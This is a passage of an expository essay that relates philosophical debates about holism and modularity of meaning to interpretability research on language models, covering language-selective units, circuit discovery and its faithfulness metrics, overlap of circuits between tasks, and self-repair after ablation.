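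His main example is a picture that most people can't make out until they hear that it shows a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. They then see the dog, and can even say which paw is farthest forward. This looks like evidence against encapsulation, since a belief has changed what they see. McClamrock suggests that it could instead be a kind of priming, as when people recognise "doctor" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "nurse". The central system may prime the visual system in a similar way, by supplying it with an image of a dog.

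On this account, the visual system uses only the incoming light, the image and its own rules. But the image it receives can depend on anything the person believes. Someone walking at night along a path she thinks is full of dangerous animals will probably prime her visual system with images of animals. McClamrock claims only that vision could work this way, and that the parts of central thinking might also pass limited information to one another.

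People also ignore much of the relevant information when they reason. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The cab was more likely green, because the probability that it was green and the witness mistook it for blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, while the probability that it was blue and the witness was right is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. Most people conclude that it was probably blue and don't use the proportion of green cabs. So a holistic account of what people ought to consider can be correct even if their actual thinking is quite local.

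McClamrock sets holism about meaning aside as a separate issue. Cornwell (2002), in *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism*, argues separately against holism about justification and holism about meaning. His argument against holism about justification is that modules can produce justified beliefs without inference. For example, a visitor who looks at a fruit bowl can be justified in believing that it appears to contain peaches, without inferring this from her other beliefs. His argument against holism about meaning is that many concepts are skills for identifying things that people can develop independently of their other beliefs.

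### Do language models separate language from reasoning?

In the human brain, the areas that specialise in language respond little to arithmetic or computer code, and people with damage confined to these areas can often still calculate and reason. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for similar specialisation in language models, using a method that neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences. A unit is one number in a layer's output, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.

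They then set the selected units to zero. Before this, all the models shown completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, one of them wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The same model still gave the usual ending when the same number of random units were set to zero instead. Across ten models, removing just 0.125% of the units considerably lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

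The method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social understanding units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for social understanding in four. Models that lost their language units couldn't do any task presented in words, unlike patients who lose much of their language but can still do arithmetic.

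In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that these are language units. A few units in a typical model have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences in activity will tend to select them. Even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model, so setting them to zero may damage everything it does. Random units are a weak control because a random sample would contain few of these outliers.

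Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead, in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five of their tasks tested the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five tested its use, such as continuing "France, whose capital," with "Paris". They required each circuit to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance when activity in the rest of the model came from an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet".

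Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways. First, they divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for two tasks about form and 0.11 for a task about form and a task about use, so the tasks about form hardly had a system of their own. Second, they tested how well the circuit for one task performed another, on a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance and 0 is its performance on the altered input. The median was 0.11 between tasks about form and 0.14 between tasks about use, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. All these scores are low, but the five tasks about form did group together when they sorted tasks by which circuits could perform them.

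Larger models show a clearer division. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the versions by the answer's sensitivity to that activity, and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

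Next, they replaced the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons replaced | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant. GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails most of the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions don't come only from differences in the tasks' vocabulary.

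The separation is also weaker among less important neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, tasks of the same kind shared 14.1% of their neurons and tasks of different kinds shared 10.2%. In the one model where they repeated the replacements, accuracy fell by 43.0 points on tasks of the same kind and by 16.6 points on the others. Many small effects outside a group can add up, as weak links between words can.

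Reasoning survived the loss of language neurons here, but not in the earlier experiment. One possible reason is that the two versions of a problem usually have the same grammar. A neuron that helps the model read both versions will be about equally active for both, so it scores low and doesn't count as a language or reasoning neuron. Replacing its activity with that from the other version would also change very little. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by setting neurons to zero in one model. Without its language neurons, the model lost 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 on the rest. In another test, after losing 5% of its neurons, the model still correctly explained how heat weakens a rubber band, but made grammatical mistakes. It evidently still understood the question, so these neurons can't be everything it uses to understand language.

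### Separate neurons and separate meanings

Fodor expected central thinking to have no specialised machinery, and separate neurons for three kinds of reasoning count against that expectation for language models. But they don't show that the reasoning is encapsulated. The neurons for different kinds of reasoning are mostly in the same middle and late layers, and their outputs go into a running sum that later components can read. To test for encapsulation, researchers could see whether a model uses social information to solve a physical problem. Suppose a man who loves practical jokes grins as he drops a bowling ball into a pool. If the model predicts that the ball will float, it has probably used social information. This still wouldn't rule out encapsulation because, as in McClamrock's account of vision, the neurons for physical reasoning might have received only the information that the ball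 was hollow.

These experiments provide even less evidence about how meanings depend on one another, because they divide a model by task, not by word. The same neurons could make verbs agree with "squirrel" and "force", and either word could appear in a problem about physics or about people's feelings. Even if the language and reasoning systems were completely separate, each could contain small clusters of related words, or every word in it could depend on every other. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to alter the use of single words.

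One task, continuing "Roses are a type of" with "flower", comes closer to the dispute about meaning. Molecularists might well count the inference from "rose" to "flower" as part of the meaning of "rose". Hanna and colleagues classed this task as one about form, but classed naming a country's capital as one about use. They therefore assumed a distinction between knowing what words mean and knowing facts about the world, close to the one Quine questioned. Their results don't clearly support this distinction. The task about roses belonged with grammar when they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, but with tasks such as keeping track of which object is in which box when they grouped tasks by shared connections.

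## How small are the circuits behind a model's behaviours?

If a word's meaning depends on only a few other words, a language model might need only a small share of its components to use that word well. Researchers usually study the narrower question of how many components a model needs for one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

### How researchers find a circuit

A typical search has five steps:

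1. Choose a task with a clear right answer, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".
2. Pair each prompt with one that differs only in the detail that matters, such as "The key on the cabinet".
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace one component's activity with its activity on the altered prompt. If "are" becomes much less probable, the component was carrying information about the number of keys.
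4. Do the same for other components, or for the connections between them, and keep those with the largest effects.
5. Ablate everything else and see whether the parts that remain still produce the right answer.

Testing every component separately takes too long in a large model, so newer methods estimate each component's effect, much as Han and colleagues did when they scored neurons.

To score the last step, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one in different conditions. Let *m* be this preference in the whole model, *c* the preference when only the circuit is working, and *b* the preference when everything is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is (*c* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*), which is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model. They also ablate the circuit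 and leave the rest of the model working. The same fraction, computed for the rest of the model, should then be close to 0. If it isn't, the rest of the model can do the task too. A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and fail this one, for example if the model contains two circuits that could each do the task alone.

### Twenty-six attention heads

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A language model computes probabilities from a score for each token, and the right name's score was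 higher by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names in the altered prompts, so that no name occurred twice. They started from the output and looked for heads that directly affected the scores of the two names. Then they worked backwards through the model, looking for heads that affected those heads. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

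| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", records that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | Uses that copied information to do the same job as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", steers the name movers away from "John" |
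| Name mover | At the final "to", copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of "Mary", perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if researchers ablate the ordinary name movers |

When they ablated all the other heads, the average gap between the names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

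They also predicted that repeating both names would cause mistakes, since on their account the model works by finding the repeated name. In one test passage, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". On passages like this, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the original sentences. So the model got the original sentences right partly by detecting which name occurred twice, which has little to do with what "gave" means.

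The size of this circuit depends on what we count. Wang and colleagues put it at 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each position in the sentence. If we count each head only once, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Neither figure includes neurons, because Wang and colleagues left them out of the search. But the model couldn't do the task when the researchers ablated all the neurons after the first layer.

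The circuit also failed the paper's hardest test, which compared results after removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. For some sets of heads, the score gap differed between the circuit and the model by as much as 3.09, so parts of the model outside the circuit must also affect the answer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A single attention head or neuron can serve many unrelated functions, so researchers at Anthropic look for circuits made of features instead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the output of a model's neurons. The second network has millions of features, but only about a hundred are active at each token, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as Texas.

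To study how the model processes a prompt, they replace the neurons with the features and add a correction for the resulting error. They also hold fixed which words each attention head takes information from. The resulting network gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and one feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Tracing these contributions back from the output produces an "attribution graph".

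The full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine in ten of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The corrections that make the substitute model match the original also matter, because nobody can interpret them. Without corrections, and with attention working normally, the team's best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

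A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The other consisted of direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", consistent with the model having memorised the answer.

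They then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This result is clear, but Lindsey and colleagues chose the example because their method worked on it. They say the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, their diagrams show a small part of what happens in the model, and they think only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe its mechanisms faithfully.

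Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's ordinary neurons instead of features. They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group never changed the top answer.

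On a simpler task, making verbs agree with their subjects, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. Again, the count covers only one kind of component and leaves out the attention heads. The circuit also looks larger if we count connections, because reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections between neurons.

### Training a model to have small circuits

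In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits smaller by changing how they trained the model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the text. These parts have 41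 connections in total, and the other 32 play no role in this task.

Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the nonzero weights have an understandable function of their own, which is far less common in ordinary models.

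Two models can predict code equally well and have circuits of very different sizes, so circuit size depends partly on how training arranges the network. A large circuit in an ordinary model therefore isn't good evidence that the behaviour itself is complicated, or that a word involved in it depends on many others.

### How much does an ordinary prediction need?

These tasks are simpler than most text. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a network is needed to predict the next word in sentences from Wikipedia. They used ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models.

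They counted a head's contribution from each word to each later word as a separate connection. With 32 layers of 32 heads each, a text of 100 tokens has about 5 million connections. They started from the output and repeatedly added the connection that contributed most at its destination, with every connection not yet added set to zero.

About 0.1% of the connections, or 5,000 in this example, were enough to recover the model's most likely next word. Using 1%, or 50,000, recovered between 40% and 60% of the probability that the model spreads over possible next words. Recovering much more took about ten times as many. Rarer words tended to need more connections.

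This looks like the graded holism described earlier, with a few strong links and many weak ones. Whether a prediction counts as local depends on how precisely one wants to reproduce it. One can ignore nearly all of the network if one only needs the most likely word, but not if one wants the probabilities of all the alternatives.

### The measured size depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that small changes in method produced very different scores. The original 87% came from replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over many sentences. Replacing it with the head's output on a single altered sentence lowered the score, and ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100%, meaning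 the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Scores also varied so much between sentences that the circuit could match the model on average without matching it on many individual sentences.

The tests can disagree even when researchers already know how a model works. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model that a compiler had built from a short program. It reads a string of characters and gives the proportion of x's so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. If researchers set this connection to zero, the model loses the positions and fails, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If they instead replace its activity with activity from another string, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every string, so the connection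 seems not to belong. Both answers are reasonable, because researchers decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

The same thing happens with the indirect-object circuit. Every sentence in the test, including the altered ones, should be completed with a name, so averaging over them preserves whatever makes the model predict a name. The circuit therefore leaves out the parts of the model that do this, even though the model needs them.

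Researchers also choose how large a component's effect must be for it to count as part of a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuit for a single prompt consists of the highest-scoring components, taken as a fixed percentage of all the components in the model. The circuit for a task consists of the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the single-prompt circuits. A stricter choice produces a smaller circuit from the same model.

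Researchers also don't usually know whether they have found the smallest circuit that works. The search in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds a set of components that is enough for a prediction 96% of the time in some models but only 44% of the time in others, and the circuit sizes it reports are upper limits. The paper adds that "share of the model" has no single meaning for models that send each token through only a few of their many blocks of neurons, because one could divide by all the blocks or only by the ones in use.

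### More than one circuit can fit

Several circuits can also pass the tests for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. The last few layers of a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow these down to one.

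Méloux and colleagues warn that results from such small networks may not hold for language models. Language models have a great deal to learn, and the paper also found fewer explanations in networks that had to learn several tasks at once.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem when they studied copying in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. After "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should predict "D". They searched for circuits using common tokens, rare tokens and some in between, repeated each search three times, and collected 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others, which suggests that the models copy rare and common tokens in the same way. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most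 groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same methods did find a real difference in models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, so the methods can detect at least some differences.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also show how a loose test can hide the problem. Many researchers choose particular connections for a circuit but test it with all the outgoing connections of its components working. Testing this way raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

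Fodor and Lepore's argument raised a similar question about whether "kill" depends on "die" in particular or only on some other words. If any of several circuits can produce a behaviour, the model needs one of them but no particular one. So finding a small circuit shows that a small part of the model is enough for the behaviour, but not that the model depends on that part in the way molecularists think a word depends on particular other words.

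### From a circuit to a word

It isn't obvious how to convert the counts of heads, neurons and connections in these experiments into the counts of words that molecularists use. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small work for many different names, so we can't infer from their number how many words "Mary" depends on.

The Dallas example comes closer, because its groups of features correspond roughly to words. The model's answer depended on "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", with no sign that it depended on unrelated words such as "squirrel". But few molecularists would say that having Austin as its capital is part of what "Texas" means. If a fact like this can have a compact circuit, compactness can't separate the inferences that fix meaning from the rest.

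The circuit also covers only one question about Texas, while the inferential role of "Texas" includes much else, such as that Houston is there and that anyone in Texas is in the United States. One of the "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues found responds to the state's law and government, which made no difference to the question about Dallas but could matter to other questions. Circuits can also differ between prompts for a single task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and then sorts the circuits into families.

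To find everything a model uses for "Texas", researchers would have to combine the circuits for all the inferences it makes with the word. Suppose there are a thousand of these inferences and each uses 200 neurons. If they all use the same neurons, the total is 200. If no two share any, the total is 200,000, more than two-fifths of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. So even if the circuit for each inference is small, a word's share of the model could be small or large, depending on how much the circuits overlap.

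## Do different tasks use the same components?

If the circuits for "Texas" overlapped with one another, together they would take up only a small part of the model. But if they also overlapped with the circuits for "squirrel", neither word would have its own separate part of the model, even if its circuits were small. Researchers have mostly compared circuits for different tasks rather than different words, so their results are only indirect evidence about overlap between words.

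### Naming a person and naming a colour

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The first is the indirect-object task, with a sentence in which Robert gives a ring to Matthew. In the second, the model reads that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and must give the colour of the pencil.

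Both tasks require the model to copy one word from a few candidates, though they look different. In both circuits, some heads detect the word that occurs twice ("Robert" or "pencil") and others, the mover heads, copy an answer. The circuits differ mainly in the step between detection and copying, where S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the name task, and three other heads steer them towards the right colour in the colour task. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both.

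The model always named one of the three colours on the table, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three S-inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they didn't single out the wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads, which the researchers hadn't altered, then paid less attention to the wrong colours. This is better evidence than the rise in accuracy, which proves little on its own because the researchers had in effect marked the wrong answers for the model. The two groups of heads seem to interact in the same way whether the candidates are names or colours.

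Other tasks had less in common with these two. One was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Its circuit had 18 components, of which 4 also appeared in the circuit for colours and 3 in the circuit for names. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, and 4 of them, all mover heads, appeared in both the colour and name circuits.

Two tasks can also follow the same procedure with different parts. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for names with the ten most important for colours in still larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five heads in one model and none in the largest. Yet several of the largest model's important heads for names did the same kind of job, copying, when the model handled colours. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly reports that six instruction-following tasks in Llama models go through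 the same general stages but share few important heads or neurons.

### How much overlap is a lot?

Hanna and colleagues measured structural overlap by dividing the shared part by everything in either circuit, which gives 25/32, or 0.78, for names and colours. The two circuits have 29 and 28 heads, so dividing by the size of the smaller circuit instead gives 25/28, or 0.89. This second measure is better for finding out whether one circuit lies inside another.

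Both measures depend on how large the circuits are. If two circuits each contain a fraction *p* of a model's components, picked at random, the first measure will be about *p* / (2 − *p*). Chance alone would therefore produce an overlap of 25% between circuits that each contain 40% of the model, but only 0.05% between circuits that each contain 0.1%. The 3.0% overlap that Han and colleagues found between different kinds of task therefore looks small but is dozens of times what chance would produce.

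Two circuits can have high structural overlap but low functional overlap, which is how well one task's circuit performs another task. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a model with about 58 million weights to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Given ABCD, for example, "reverse" produces DCBA, "swap" produces DBCA and "shift" produces BCDA. The circuits for these three operations had a structural overlap of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs, but they were worse than other circuits at one another's tasks.

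The circuit for copying a string was the smallest, and most of it was contained in the others. The circuits for "repeat" (ABCDABCD) and "swap" could copy a string, but the copying circuit couldn't repeat or swap. This resembles the one-way dependence Dummett looked for between words.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits, keeping every component that belonged to either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", which produces ABCDD, but their combination got it right 78% of the time. Other combinations did less well. Combining the "reverse" and "swap" circuits produced a circuit that shifted strings correctly 33% of the time, but it reversed them correctly only 45% of the time, compared with 96% for the "reverse" circuit alone. If circuits were self-contained, adding a second one shouldn't make the first so much worse. Some new abilities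 are also to be expected, because a combined circuit is larger and so closer to the whole model, which can do all ten tasks.

### Heads, blocks and neurons

Whether unrelated tasks share components depends on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models. When the components were attention heads and blocks of all the neurons in a layer, the circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the components were single neurons, nearly all pairs of tasks had an overlap close to zero, and this gap in accuracy loss was 29.4 points.

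In one of the models, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were blocks of neurons. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block but use different neurons in it. The measured overlap also depends on the search method. Two methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks.

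Han and colleagues suggest why different tasks might use different neurons. If two kinds of reasoning shared neurons, training that improved one would tend to disturb the other.

The neurons also varied between prompts within a task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits typically made up 3.9% of each circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. If the neurons used in a model's inferences with "Texas" vary as much, those inferences could together use a large share of the model.

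A word also doesn't seem to have a fixed circuit that the model uses for every purpose. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that five models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". But the models used a different circuit to spell out the first expression in words without calculating it. The circuits depended more on the task than on the vocabulary.

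It isn't clear how to count circuits, because the count can depend on the examples used to find them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found from an equal mixture of examples of two tasks worked for both, but a circuit found from either task alone didn't work for the other. A researcher might therefore report one shared circuit or two, depending on whether they started with the mixture or the separate tasks. Two tasks can also share components merely because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for a pair of tasks that both require a "yes" or "no". The shared heads may weigh evidence, or they may just help produce the answer.

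### "Small" in three languages

Different tasks can share features too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active in all three cases, though only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

The researchers could change parts of this process separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small". When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". Both answers were in the language of the question. The first change required features six times as active as normal, so it doesn't show how the model behaves under ordinary conditions.

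The researchers also compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap between languages was greatest in the model's middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. This doesn't conflict with the finding that larger versions of GPT-2 shared fewer heads between the names and colours tasks, because translations express the same content and those tasks don't.

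Some of the overlap might come from features unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position in a text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed more overlap in longer passages and checked whether such features explained it. In translated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, while in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less, as one would expect if the shared features track what the text is about. The sharing also doesn't depend on English dominating the training text, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found it in models whose training text had no dominant language.

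### Shared operations and shared content

The mover heads perform a general operation, copying, on whatever the text supplies. The features for "small" represent one particular thing, and the model uses them to answer many questions. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in a Llama model with 70 billion weights that contains both a general operation and a representation of one particular thing.

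Researchers gave a language model a list and asked it to find the fruit. A small set of attention heads, called filter heads, attended to the right item. An attention head selects words by comparing them with a list of numbers called its query. The researchers then took the queries from the fruit prompt and put them into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. That list also contained a fruit. In such tests, the model chose the item that fitted the transplanted query 86% of the time. The same heads worked nearly as well for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%) and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). So the heads pick out items that meet a condition, and the query supplies the content of that condition, such as being a fruit.

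Molecularists can accept shared operations, which resemble general rules of inference. The rule for inferring "p" from "p and q" applies to sentences about squirrels and sentences about murder, but nobody concludes that "squirrel" depends on "murder". Similarly, a model's use of the same heads to copy "Matthew" and "blue" is no reason to think that either word depends on the other. Ablating those heads would disrupt the copying of both words, but only because the model uses them for both.

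Shared content is more of a threat, but it ties meanings together only if changing it for one use also changes the others. Replacing "small" with "hot" changed the model's activity on a single prompt, not its weights, so the model would have handled "small" normally in the next text. An experiment on grammar comes closer to testing this. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that removing only the features that several languages shared reduced a classifier's performance to near chance across those languages.

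Which uses change together also matters. If the uses of "small" and its French equivalent changed together, a molecularist could reply that the two words mean the same thing. If changing what the model represents about Texas also changed its use of "Dallas" and "Houston", that would suggest a cluster, as a local holist expects. It would support global holism only if the change also affected unrelated words like "squirrel" and "unless".

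Some features are hard to classify as either operations or facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model work out that the year was 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998. The feature looks like an operation because it applies to so many subjects, but it also contains a particular fact of arithmetic. Quine doubted that we can sharply separate rules from beliefs, so a follower of his would expect such cases.

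The comparison with rules also assumes that a shared head does the same thing in every task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts describing which arrows connect three points. If arrows lead from A to B and from B to C, but none leads directly from A to C, the model should answer "true" when asked whether there is a path from A through B to C, and "false" when asked whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. In one model, switching from the first question to the second more than doubled one head's effect on a later head, although the facts in the prompt were the same. In two other models, altering the activity in an early layer made the same heads respond to a different fact, although the written instruction had not changed. Finding the same head in two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share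 a rule.

A holist can reply that even truly general operations belong to every word's inferential role. If "and" worked differently, people would draw different conclusions from sentences about squirrels, murder and everything else, so every word's meaning depends on "and".

A molecularist can accept this if the dependence runs one way. In the table of dependencies described earlier, the column for "and" would be full, so "and" wouldn't be separable from the other words, but the row for "squirrel" could still be nearly empty. Global holism also requires "and" to depend on "squirrel". A holist who identifies meaning with the whole inferential role will say it does, because the role of "and" includes inferences from sentences about squirrels. But she would say so even if no two tasks in any model shared a head, so evidence of shared components doesn't support her conclusion.

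## What happens when a component is removed?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers ablate a component and infer what it does from what changes. This works only if the rest of the model carries on as before, and often it doesn't. In an effect called self-repair, later components may change what they add to the running sum and restore part of the lost behaviour without retraining.

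### A head and its backup

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds nothing while A is working. If researchers ablate A, B supplies 1.4, so the score falls by only 0.6. Ablating B alone changes nothing, and ablating both lowers the score by 2.0. Someone who tested the heads one at a time and added up the losses would get 0.6, less than a third of the loss from ablating both.

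Suppose also that a contribution of 1.0 is enough for the right answer. Then either head is sufficient on its own and neither is necessary, though the model needs at least one. If the answer required 1.6, A would be necessary, because B can supply only 1.4. So a head can be necessary for one answer and not for another, even if it contributes the same amount to both.

Wang and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects. When they ablated all three name movers, which copy "Mary" to the output, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, compensated for most of the loss. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during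 training so that it learns to work without them.

### How much comes back?

A model can partly compensate for the loss of an attention layer even if it was trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such a model, a 32-layer member of the Chinchilla family with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of all the attention heads in one layer with their output on other prompts. In one example, when they did this to layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more to the model's answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some later neurons that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. When the affected layer was near the middle of the model, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

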